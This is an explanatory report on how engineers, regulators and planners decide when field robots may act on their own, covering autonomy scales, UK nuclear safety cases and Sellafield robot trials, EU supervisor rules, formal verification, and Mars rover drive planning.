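# How people judge whether a robot may act on its own in unknown or changing environments

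## What is decided when a robot is allowed to act on its own?

Field robots work outside factories and laboratories, in places such as collapsed buildings, rooms that hold radioactive material, the seabed and other planets. Most of them can do part of their work without anyone steering. The assessor, usually an engineer, operator or scientist who knows the robot well, decides how much of the work it may do this way. The supervisor watches the robot while it works and may step in. One person often does both jobs.

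*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a paper from the University of Colorado at Boulder and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, describes a typical case. A team searching for survivors after a disaster sends in a ground robot because the area is too dangerous for people. The supervisor stays at a safe distance and receives video and telemetry (continuous measurements of the robot's position, speed, battery and so on). She uses these to decide whether to drive the robot herself or let it drive itself. She sees the rubble only through the robot's camera, so her choice depends on what she believes the robot can do. If she overestimates its abilities, she may send it beyond its limits without noticing.

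### Autonomy and its levels

The international standards body ISO (2021) counts a machine as a robot only if it has some degree of autonomy, meaning it can do its intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on decisions. A welding robot also senses and corrects its own motion, but engineers have arranged the factory so that it meets only the variations they planned for. An autonomous robot has to work out for itself how to respond to things nobody listed in advance. Autonomy, then, is a robot's capacity to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without direct human control.

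In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The EU's new Machinery Regulation provides for such a supervisor, who receives information and alerts from an autonomous mobile machine and can stop and restart it, according to CEMA's summary for makers of farm equipment, *The new machinery regulation is published*.

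The level of autonomy describes how a person and a robot divide control. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out ten levels, from full human control to none. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. Four of the ten levels show how the scale works. Suppose the search robot comes to a gap under a fallen beam.

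- Level 1: the person decides and does everything. The supervisor steers the robot through the gap with a joystick.
- Level 5: the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. The robot shows a route under the beam and waits for a yes.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. The robot shows the same route and sets off after ten seconds unless the supervisor stops it.
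- Level 10: the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The robot goes under the beam, and the supervisor has no say.

A robot's level of autonomy can change during a task, and either the person or the robot can start the change. Roboticists call this variable autonomy.

A robot's level of autonomy records who decides, but not how well. Two robots at level 10 may differ enormously in how often they get stuck, as Gyagenda and Roth (2023) point out about the similar scale for self-driving cars in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*. They also describe a test of ten autonomy-rating schemes on six drones. Only one scheme could place all six without ambiguity, and it could not distinguish a remotely piloted drone from one able to fly unsupervised. An assessor therefore also needs to know a robot's competence, which is the probability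 that it achieves a stated outcome in a stated environment.

### In the loop and on the loop

The supervisor's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, although this is only one step on the scale. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare her approval at level 5 to a gate, because the robot does nothing until she gives it. This puts her "in the loop". At level 6 she holds a switch. The robot acts by default and she can stop or redirect it, which puts her "on the loop". The difference matters most when the supervisor looks away or the radio link drops, because a level 5 robot will then wait in front of the beam while a level 6 robot goes under it.

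Both phrases come from control engineering, where the loop is a feedback circuit. Sensors feed a controller, the controller drives motors, and the sensors measure the result. A person can join that circuit from a distance. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to using "human in the loop" for decision software that has no such feedback, and say vendors use the phrase to suggest safety that nobody has demonstrated. They accept the phrase for robots. Their distinction between information and control is still useful in the field, because a supervisor with a good video feed but no working stop button can watch the robot but can't stop it.

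One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. She can influence the braking only in advance, if she can adjust how readily the car brakes. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

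### Why permission for one site does not carry over to another

An environment is unknown if neither the assessor nor the robot has a reliable map or model of it before the mission. In an unsurveyed, water-filled cavity beneath an ice shelf, for example, the ice and seabed may hardly move during a dive, but no one knows beforehand where they are. An environment is dynamic if it changes during the mission in ways that matter to the task. Rescuers may have the floor plan of a damaged building and still lose a robot in it because debris keeps falling. A robot can map an unknown place as it goes, but in a dynamic place the map goes out of date, sometimes before the robot has returned along the route it mapped.

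*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester that brought roboticists together with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One of its cases was a wheeled robot that photographs the inside of a room containing radioactive material. The mission plan assumes that the robot receives a detailed map of the inspection points, that its charging station is outside the room, and that radiation stays stable once the robot is inside. Anyone deciding whether this robot may work alone has to judge those assumptions as well as the robot. If the radiation rises, the evidence used to permit the mission no longer applies to the conditions in the room.

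The workshop's pier inspection robots check underwater poles and return to the surface by themselves when the battery runs low or a fault occurs. This fallback is sensible at a pier but would be dangerous under an ice shelf, where there is no open surface to return to and the robot would be pressed against the ice.

The decision depends on the task as much as the place. Gyagenda and Roth score a robot's reliability at a capability by dividing the error variance the task permits by the robot's own error variance, and they set the score to zero if the robot's variance is larger. One of their examples is keeping a car in its lane, to within 20% of the lane's width or, more strictly, to within 4%. If a hypothetical car has a typical error of 10% of the width, and all three percentages are treated as standard deviations, the same car scores (20/10)², or 4, against the loose requirement and 0 against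 the strict one. Because the score depends on the task, they limit any statement about autonomy to a specific task and operating domain. A draft of ISO's robot vocabulary likewise refers to evaluating the degree of autonomy "for a particular application".

Track records need the same care. California's vehicle authority uses the disengagement rate, which measures how often self-driving test cars drop out of autonomous mode, but Gyagenda and Roth observe that a company can lower its rate by picking easy routes, hours and weather. A hundred clean runs in one tunnel are good evidence about that tunnel but weaker evidence about the next one. Participants in the Manchester workshop said that reusing robots beyond their original safety limits was a separate difficulty. They also wanted every assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use)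 to state its assumptions about the robot and the environment.

### Before, during and after the mission

Before a mission, the assessor bases her judgement on tests, simulations, earlier missions and any available knowledge of the site. She can also decide then where the robot may go, how fast it may move, and when it must turn back. Baum and Laux treat such advance limits as a form of human control in themselves, as long as people can revise them in the light of experience.

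During the mission, the supervisor has better information but less time. Falling debris or an unexpected obstacle can make the earlier judgement out of date within minutes, which is one reason researchers want robots to estimate their own competence as they work. The ground may also turn out to be easier than the assessor feared, and it may then be reasonable to give more freedom to a robot that began under close control.

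After the mission, the team can compare what it expected with what happened and change the limits for next time. But only a judgement made during the mission can change an action already under way, and only if the supervisor notices the problem in time and the robot receives her command.

### Two errors and a break-even rule

The assessor can grant autonomy to a robot that will fail, and lose the robot, the mission or both. She can also withhold autonomy from a robot that would have succeeded, and take up a supervisor's time with work the robot could have done alone. This second error is hard to detect because nobody sees how the robot would have performed without supervision. The first error can also lead to the second, since people who have watched a robot fail unexpectedly tend to rely on it less afterwards, even for tasks it does well.

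Expected values give a simple way to weigh the two. Let p_alone be the probability that the robot fails when it acts alone, p_supervised the probability that it fails with a supervisor watching, and the loss whatever a failure would cost. Acting alone has an expected cost of p_alone × loss. Supervision has an expected cost of p_supervised × loss, plus the cost of the supervision itself. Acting alone is therefore the cheaper choice if

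(p_alone − p_supervised) × loss < cost of supervision.

In an invented example, a robot fails on 5% of missions alone and 2% under supervision. A failure costs 1,000,000, and supervision costs 20,000 per mission. Supervision lowers the probability of failure by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, which saves an expected 30,000 per mission. This is more than the 20,000 it costs, so under the rule the assessor should have the robot supervised.

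The answer is sensitive to the probabilities. With these costs, the break-even point is p_alone = 0.04. An assessor who estimated the robot's chance of failing alone at 3.5% would value supervision at 15,000, which is less than it costs, and would let the robot act alone. If the true chance was 5%, her mistake would cost 10,000 per mission on average, and she could run many missions before the error was clear from the losses.

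*Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a similar calculation for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It depends on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions, and how likely a failure is to begin with. Neither calculation assumes that the human option is the safe one. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) notes that operators can prevent a robot from getting stuck but also introduce errors and interruptions of their own. If supervision does not reduce the chance of failure, the left side of the inequality is zero or negative, and paying for a supervisor is a waste.

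The rule assumes that the owner cares only about average outcomes, but an institute with a single irreplaceable vehicle may reasonably be more cautious. It also assumes that every loss can be measured on one scale, and a possible injury to a bystander is hard to express in money.

### When nobody can supervise

People can supervise a robot only if they have a link to it and enough time to use it. An autonomous underwater vehicle, or AUV, is a robot submarine that runs without a pilot or a control cable. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data over a limited range, so operators can't supervise an AUV far under an ice shelf. They can communicate with a rover on Mars, but a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, so an order to stop at a ledge would arrive long after a wheel had gone over it.

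In such places there is no supervised version of the mission, so p_supervised drops out of the comparison. The assessor can still trim the plan, for instance by shortening the route, but she then has to approve or reject the mission as a whole. While the AUV is under the ice, nobody approves each turn it makes or monitors it, ready to intervene.

Keeping the robot at home carries no risk of losing it, but nobody collects the results. If the loss includes both the vehicle and the results, the robot should go when p_alone × loss is less than the value of the results. The invented robot from the earlier calculation fails on 5% of runs, with a loss of 1,000,000, so its expected loss is 50,000. It should go if the results are worth 100,000, but stay on the ship if they are worth only 40,000. The robot is no safer than it was in the earlier calculation, where it needed a supervisor, but the alternative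 here is to collect no results.

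## Who decides today, and what evidence do the rules ask for?

In Britain's nuclear industry, the company that runs a site decides whether a robot may work there, and it must be able to justify that decision to a regulator. The industry is a useful main case because its permission process is formal and its regulator has published several years of discussion about robots and artificial intelligence.

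### Who does what on a nuclear site

The company that holds a nuclear site's licence is legally responsible for safety there. At Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England that is being cleaned up, this is Sellafield Ltd. The licensee proposes the robot, assesses the risks and prepares a safety case (an assurance case for a nuclear activity). It can buy the robot and much of the analysis from contractors, but it stays legally accountable, according to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). It therefore needs enough expertise of its own to judge what it is buying.

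The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety and security, and the Environment Agency regulates radioactive waste and discharges. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets the licensee choose how to reach them, so inspectors judge the licensee's argument for a particular use of a robot. Site licence conditions add some procedure. Under Condition 22, the licensee sorts modifications and experiments on existing plant by how much they matter to safety, and ONR can require its agreement before the more serious ones go ahead. A small trial may need only the licensee's approval.

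Under Condition 12, only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" may carry out duties that could affect safety, and the licensee appoints some of them as "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. The assessor's job is therefore shared by several people, including the engineers who prepare and check the safety case and the staff who run the robot.

For a robot that uses AI, ONR wants these people to have both specialist knowledge of AI and a deep understanding of the task, a combination that is still rare in the industry. Operators should know what the system is for, how it can fail and when to doubt it. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency discussed this with companies and researchers. Participants wanted operators to begin with "a spirit of distrust" and overrule the AI when necessary. They also expected that operators might one day have to justify overruling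 it.

### What a safety case must show

A safety case has to show that the licensee has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British practice, the licensee must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than the break-even rule, under which an assessor who valued supervision at 15,000 would not pay 20,000 for it. Under ALARP, if the loss was harm to people, the licensee would probably have to pay for the supervisor, because a cost one third above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

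The safety case also has to compare the robot with the alternatives over its whole life. Sending a robot into a contaminated room in place of a worker spares that worker a dose of radiation, which counts in the robot's favour, but a breakdown can mean that people have to go back into the area the robot was meant to keep them out of. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) describes workshops where nuclear operators, researchers and regulators raised this problem. The participants also noted that the safety case may have to cover the robot's transport, cleaning and maintenance as well as the room where it works.

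Operating data for a new technology is rarely plentiful. ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a while, provided the licensee keeps the risk tolerable and ALARP. The licensee can start with strict controls, collect evidence during early operation, and relax those that prove unnecessary.

### A robot takes a swab at Sellafield

Sellafield has introduced Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in stages. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes a first stage in 2022/23, when staff looked for suitable tasks and showed that Spot could find its way through complex layouts and make stable 3D scans. In 2023/24 Spot completed inspection routes in a highly radiological area, where workers need full protective equipment. In 2025 Sellafield and the engineering company AtkinsRéalis tested whether people could operate Spot from outside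 the site boundary (AtkinsRéalis, 2025). The operators sat in a science park in Whitehaven while Spot walked through what World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield* called a non-critical area. Sellafield had already used Spot in harsher places, but it tested operating it from farther away in an area where a failure would matter less.

Sellafield's health physics staff wipe paper filters over surfaces hundreds of times a day to check for contamination. RAICo, a robotics collaboration whose members include Sellafield Ltd, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the University of Manchester, developed a tool that lets Spot do the wiping. According to *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, an announcement from February 2026, the first test took place at a fusion research facility in 2025 and involved no radioactive material. Sellafield's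 Remote Technology Group then planned a trial in an area that did contain radioactive material. Spot entered a restricted area, inspected a simulated spill, wiped a surface and brought back a sample of blue chalk, which stood in for the contamination.

An operator did the swabbing by teleoperation, using a haptic controller that lets the user feel forces through the hand. Software turned the operator's hand movements into commands for Spot's arm. Spot balances and places its feet on its own, and it can also carry out inspection missions autonomously, so this task used less autonomy than the robot is capable of.

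The public announcement names the group that planned the trial but not who approved it, and it leaves out the safety case. It does show how the team built up evidence, first away from radioactive material, then near it with a harmless substance on the swab. A trial with real contamination would be the next step.

### What would justify an autonomous robot

The most detailed British discussion of a nuclear robot working by itself concerns a hypothetical robot. It took place in 2023 in a "regulatory sandbox", an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* reports the results. One of the two examples was a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure in which robot arms would process highly radioactive material that technicians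 now handle manually. In one version, a person controls the arms remotely and an AI system pushes back against dangerous movements. In the other, the robot does the whole job while a person supervises from a distance.

Participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on the AI component, and they feared that such figures would encourage the wrong behaviour. This is a problem for the break-even rule, which needs a probability of failure. Participants looked instead for ways to make a failure harmless. The main one they identified was to replace the glovebox with a container that could withstand any force the arms might exert in a fault. The AI could then make a bad mistake without releasing the material. Designers could also use weaker arms, or check the finished product instead of every movement.

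The same thinking shaped the operator's role. If the AI failed, the machine would put itself into a safe state without relying on the operator to step in quickly, so the operator would have enough time to decide what to do.

This approach suits a sealed container, such as a glovebox whose walls engineers can strengthen, better than most field sites. Engineers can't reinforce a collapsed building before the search robot goes in, and an AUV under an ice shelf may have no safe state it can reach.

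Participants wanted developers to freeze the AI's software and control any changes to it. They doubted that a licensee could justify giving any safety role to a system that keeps learning, because its behaviour might drift from what the licensee had approved. They also suggested moving some acceptance tests from the factory to the site, where lighting and temperature may differ from those in the training data. A licensee that moves an AI system to a new operation should assume that the old training data are no longer adequate.

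### The 2026 sandbox and Adelard's levels of autonomy

In announcing its April 2026 report on a second sandbox, ONR called Britain's regulatory framework "well-suited" to accommodating AI. The report itself is more guarded. Participants had limited information, and found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with the framework. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

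None of the proposed systems was a robot that navigates on its own. One AI system would look for defects in radiographs of welds. Another, at Sellafield, would monitor how drops of radioactive sludge deform and advise staff how far to fill a waste container, but qualified staff would make the final decision. A third would identify waste items on camera, and a separate gamma detector that does not use AI would check each one. This third system's detection performance was about 80%, whereas the existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category. The conclusion therefore supports AI that works with people and independent checks, but it is weak evidence about a mobile robot working alone.

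Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote two research reports to help ONR plan for more demanding uses. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) covers the possible benefits and problems of AI in nuclear operations. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes an order in which to tackle them, and uses four levels of autonomy. It rates relative risk as low for informative and advisory systems, which take no action themselves, medium for systems with limited control, and high for fully autonomous systems. These ratings only compare the levels with each other, so an advisory system could still be very dangerous if it misled staff during a critical operation.

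Adelard also rates systems by what a failure would affect and how easily anyone would notice it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The difference between the rows matters for field robots. If an inspection robot stops in a doorway, its supervisor can see that something is wrong, but if it misjudges its position and sends back sharp photographs of the wrong pipe, she may not notice for weeks. Adelard warns against assuming that a person will step in when a faulty output looks plausible. Adelard also leaves the frequency of failures out of the ratings because that frequency may be hard to determine for AI. The glovebox group reached a similar conclusion.

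Adelard advises developing and trying out assurance methods for levels of autonomy up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. It judges that the British nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases of this work.

### The supervisor in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), addresses autonomy through machine design. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, including organisations that build machines for their own use. It specifies what a supervisor must be able to see and do, but does not give permission for individual missions.

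The rules apply to "autonomous mobile machinery", which has a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. The supervisor watches from a distance through a "supervisory function" and does not have to watch all the time. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires the following where such a function is relevant:

- The supervisor receives enough information for "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area.
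- The information alerts her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require her to intervene.
- Through this function she can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- She can do these things only while she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through something like a camera, and while its protective devices are operational.
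- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must be unable to operate.

This puts the supervisor on the loop. She cannot use the function to steer the machine through a difficult gap, because that is a driver's job and the regulation has separate rules for drivers. Read literally, the fourth requirement limits stopping as well as starting, so a failed camera could take away her remote stop. Even so, the machine should not depend on her for safety, because its control system must perform the safety functions by itself. The machine must also work in a protected enclosure or detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

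The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date unchanged in the version consolidated on 29 May 2026. Machines placed on the market before then under the older Machinery Directive can still be sold. Some field robots may fall outside the rules because the regulation excludes seagoing vessels, which may include some autonomous underwater vehicles, and machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

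For the robots the regulation covers, its demand for a complete and accurate view is hard to meet in an unknown environment. A robot exploring a flooded tunnel may detect only what is a few metres ahead, and its supervisor sees only what it sends back. If losing the link also disables the supervisory function, the robot must not continue. Where current technology cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close as possible. Unlike the British nuclear rules, the regulation does not include qualifications and experience in its definition of a supervisor, although manufacturers must indicate whether users need particular training.

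### Building an assurance case for an inspection robot

An assurance case starts with a claim, gives an argument for it and supports the argument with evidence. Adelard drew up a mock case for the 2023 sandbox whose main claim was that a system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Nobody can test this directly, so the argument replaces it with the claim that the system meets a list of requirements. This substitution works only if meeting the requirements would make the system acceptable, so the case has to support that too. The argument then splits the new claim into two parts, that the system meets the requirements at the start and that it will continue to meet them.

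The wheeled robot from the Manchester workshop, which photographs a room containing radioactive material, can illustrate the steps. A simplified case for it might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the robot can photograph the inspection points in this room with acceptable risk.
- **Requirements:** it keeps a set distance from containers, returns to its charger in time and stops safely after a fault.
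- **Argument that the requirements are enough:** engineers have searched systematically for hazards, and every hazard they found has a requirement that controls it.
- **Evidence that the robot meets them now:** simulations, tests in a copy of the room, and a restricted trial in the real one.
- **Evidence that it will go on meeting them:** checks for worn motors and drifting sensors, control over software updates, and new tests after important changes.
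- **Assumptions:** the map of inspection points is right and the radiation stays stable.

Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the regulators and roboticists at the workshop wanted a case to cover fallback modes and foreseeable misuse as well as normal operation. It should also show that operators can intervene when they need to and that the robot's safety system works independently of its AI. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of what the robot does.

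Each kind of evidence has its limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, such as where it should touch the object and how much force it should use, then checked them by mathematical analysis, in simulation and on a physical test rig. The software monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. But the limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

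Another of their examples is a drone that inspects underground mines, where it cannot use GPS and may lose its radio signal. The safety case focuses on whether the drone can retrace its path and land safely after a failure. The hazards include collisions and, at worst, fire or an explosion. The team combined a hazard analysis with laboratory experiments and a simulator that models mines and the obstacles in them. This is good evidence about the hazards the team thought of. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the team listed every hazard, and nobody can check that list against an unknown environment beforehand.

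### What a proof about a robot can establish

Tests examine a sample of the situations a robot might meet. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or design has a stated property in every situation a model covers. The Manchester robot's developers formally verified its safety agent, which is software that monitors the robot's behaviour and takes corrective action.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) explains how this could work for a rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste in steel drums. A decision-making program holds "beliefs", statements derived from sensor readings, such as "there is an obstacle on the way to waypoint B". It uses these to choose among plans that people wrote in advance. If it believes the way to B is blocked, it might go to waypoint C. A tool called a model checker then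 searches every possible run of the program in the model for one that breaks a given rule.

Suppose the rule is that the rover must stay at least 1 metre from any drum. The model checker can prove this statement:

Whenever the rover believes that a waypoint is too close to a drum, it does not choose to go there.

The licensee cares about a slightly different one:

Whenever a waypoint is too close to a drum, the rover does not go there.

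To establish the second statement from the first, the licensee must also show that the rover always detects when a waypoint is too close, and that its wheels take it where the program sends it. Suppose the rover's map puts a drum 1.2 metres from a waypoint when the real distance is 0.8 metres. The rover goes there and breaks the rule, yet the proof is still correct, because the waypoint was far enough away on the rover's map.

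A better proof would not remove this gap. Engineers can make the model very general, for instance by letting the sensors report any combination of readings. The first statement may then hold at any site, but it is still about beliefs. A proof about the rover's real distance from the drums needs assumptions about where the drums are and how well the sensors detect them. If one of these assumptions is false at the real site, the proof guarantees nothing about that distance. Only measurements can show whether the assumptions hold, and nobody has those measurements before a mission in an unknown environment. Farrell and colleagues list modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems.

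The proof still helps an assessor. If she knows that the program will not choose an action that would break the distance rule according to its data, she can concentrate on the map, the sensors and the wheels. Luckcuck and colleagues also propose that an inspector could ask the program before a mission why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The program would test the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it. They had not yet implemented this.

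### From no standard practice to emerging practice

Formal verification needs precise rules to check a system against. For self-driving cars and pilotless aircraft, researchers have translated rules written for human drivers and pilots into logic and proved that a system obeys some or all of them. Luckcuck and Farrell explain that this is harder in the nuclear sector. Its tasks vary so much that regulators rely on general principles, which are difficult to translate into logic.

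Two workshops with ONR examined four robotic systems that nuclear operators had proposed or were already using, two for laser cutting and two for remote handling or maintenance. Participants considered the hazards of each system as it was, and then under autonomous control. The discussions revealed no standard good practice for developing robots or autonomous systems so that they can be robustly verified. ONR had no guidance specific to autonomous systems at the time.

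The gap extended beyond nuclear sites. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) found that most existing standards contained little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty. They proposed that developers and regulators divide an autonomous system into three layers. The lowest layer reacts to the surroundings, for example by keeping a robot upright. The middle layer follows explicit rules, such as a minimum distance from a drum. The top layer applies broader principles when rules conflict or do not fit the situation. A regulator can then ask for different evidence about each layer, such as physical tests of balance for the lowest and formal verification of rule-following for the middle.

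Fisher and colleagues also argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as it did. A car that speeds because it stored the wrong speed limit has a different fault from one that speeds to avoid a crash. The two are easier to tell apart if the car's program represents its beliefs explicitly.

Since 2020, representatives of ONR have helped to write a set of principles for autonomous robots in hazardous places. Under these principles, autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". A 2021 research report for ONR concluded that ONR's general safety principles were strong but that the guidance needed interpretation before it could be applied to AI. ONR (2024) published its approach to regulating AI, and later that year it issued joint principles with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The two sandboxes and Adelard's 2026 reports added worked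 examples and a research plan.

These documents give a licensee much more guidance than it had in 2020, but they are not an established standard for autonomous robots. In the 2026 sandbox report, ONR describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as emerging and "yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny". Research commissioned by ONR found no suitable way so far to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, although ONR now sees signs that careful system design may make this possible in some applications. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own framework of evidence.

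## How do rover planners decide when a Mars rover may drive itself?

Every NASA Mars rover since Sojourner in 1997 has had some ability to drive itself, but the people who plan its drives choose when to use it. NASA's newest rover, the car-sized, six-wheeled Perseverance, landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California plan its drives and have published detailed accounts of how they decide what the rover may do alone, and of drives that went wrong.

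### Why nobody steers a rover live

The signal delay rules out teleoperation even though Perseverance's top speed is only 4.2 centimetres per second. If a signal takes 20 minutes each way, the rover can travel about 100 metres between photographing a rock and receiving an order to stop.

Contact is also intermittent. The rover generally has to stand still to communicate with Earth or with the orbiters that relay its data. Data from one drive sometimes arrive too late for the next planning shift. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) explains that the planners work five days a week, so a Friday plan usually covers three sols (Martian days).

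Since the planners cannot supervise a drive, they control it through the plan. A limit in the plan, such as a maximum tilt, can stop the rover. Unlike a supervisor, a limit works only for dangers that somebody anticipated and that the rover can measure.

### From the orbital map to the day's commands

Planners choose the general route long before the drive. In early 2022 they wanted to take Perseverance to an ancient river delta 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line, but the direct route crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops. They chose a 4.8-kilometre detour using orbital images in which each pixel covers 30 to 60 centimetres. They expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 metres per sol by itself on the detour, but less than 50 metres on many sols of the direct route.

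The planners forecast 22 drives, and the rover took 24. Rankin and colleagues attribute the difference to a computer reset and a scientific side trip. The forecast was good, but the case was fairly easy because the planners had picked a kind of terrain the rover had already crossed by itself.

Each planning day starts with an engineer, called the mobility downlink analyst, checking whether a fault stopped the previous drive early, whether all the rover's wheels are on the ground, and whether new images show hazards near or under it. The analyst then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for further driving, whereas teams that send AUVs under ice have asked experts for a numerical probability of loss. The 2022 campaign had one No-Go for driving, after the software reset mid-drive.

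If the answer is Go, engineers called rover planners build a 3D model of the ground from the rover's latest images. They typically choose the first stretch of the path themselves, up to 30 metres, and simulate how the rover will move over it. Then they set waypoints up to about 120 metres apart and turn on AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system. Software tools check the commands before the team sends them to Mars.

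For each stretch the planners can choose among several drive modes, which Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, set out:

- **Commanded path:** the rover follows the path the planners drew, without using its cameras to check its progress.
- **Commanded path with position checks:** the rover follows the planners' path, and software tracks features of the ground from image to image to measure how far it has really moved. This is called visual odometry.
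- **Guarded driving:** the rover follows the planners' path but stops if its own map shows a hazard ahead.
- **Self-navigation:** the software chooses the path between waypoints and steers around hazards.

The rover therefore has the most freedom where the planners know least about the ground. They can inspect the first 30 metres in the rover's images. Beyond that, they rely mainly on the orbital map, where a rock half a metre wide may fill only one pixel, but the rover will have close-up images of that ground when it gets there.

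On the second and third sols of a weekend plan, the rover relies entirely on AutoNav to avoid hazards. In April 2022, the planners even added waypoints to a drive without knowing how far the rover had got. The rover covered 699.9 metres over three sols this way. The analyst could assess only an earlier drive because data from the latest one had not arrived.

### Limits in place of a supervisor

Planners draw keep-out zones around places the rover must avoid, such as possible sand traps, and keep-in zones that it must not leave. These zones protect the rover only if it has a good estimate of its own position, and the error in that estimate grows as it drives. AutoNav therefore keeps the rover farther from zone boundaries as the error grows. If a safe corridor between two keep-out zones is 30 metres wide, and the rover may be up to 15 metres to either side of its estimated position, no path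 through the corridor is certain to stay out of both zones.

In the 2022 campaign, the planners had marked keep-out zones along two crater rims. About 470 metres into a weekend plan, the rover stopped because it could find no safe path between the zones. The planners had expected this and could use new images to correct the position and send the rover through.

Perseverance can now correct its position estimate by itself. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, the rover compared its images with an orbital map stored on board. The comparison runs on a commercial processor with faulty memory, so the software accepts a position only if two runs agree, nominally to within 10 centimetres. The first run failed, but the next two gave identical results.

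Tilt limits that are too cautious can create extra work for rover planners. Engineers originally barred AutoNav from slopes above 16 degrees, a limit they based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand dunes. The limit caused little trouble on the crater floor, but from 20 March to 24 May 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks made self-navigation impossible. Planners spent those two months manually guiding Perseverance along a passable route that AutoNav's settings had ruled out.

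The engineers then raised the tilt limit after simulations indicated that this would not harm overall performance. Perseverance later navigated by itself on slopes above 20 degrees. The engineers sent a larger software update in August 2025, although they had not finished testing it on the rover's twin on Earth, whose motors they had removed for other tests. They kept the untested driving features switched off.

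Planners can also loosen a limit for a single drive. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and two drives ended early. For the third, the planners turned off the usual rule about such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The ground had also proved firm on the earlier drives. The rover reached terrain with more visible features, where visual odometry worked normally again.

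### How the software tests a path

Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe the software at the core of AutoNav, called ENav. In the version they tested before the landing, it repeats these steps:

1. The rover photographs the ground with a pair of cameras. The software calculates heights from the differences between the two images and adds them to a map.
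2. The software gives each patch of ground a cost based on its tilt and roughness. A patch that is too steep or lies in a keep-out zone has an infinite cost.
3. The software lists possible paths. Each consists of one of 14 initial turns (including no turn), one of 11 arcs three metres long, and another of 11 such arcs. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, reaching about six metres ahead.
4. The software ranks the paths by cost, including the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the end of each path. It then tests the cheapest ones for safety.
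5. The rover drives the first metre of the best path that passes, or makes the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle starts again.

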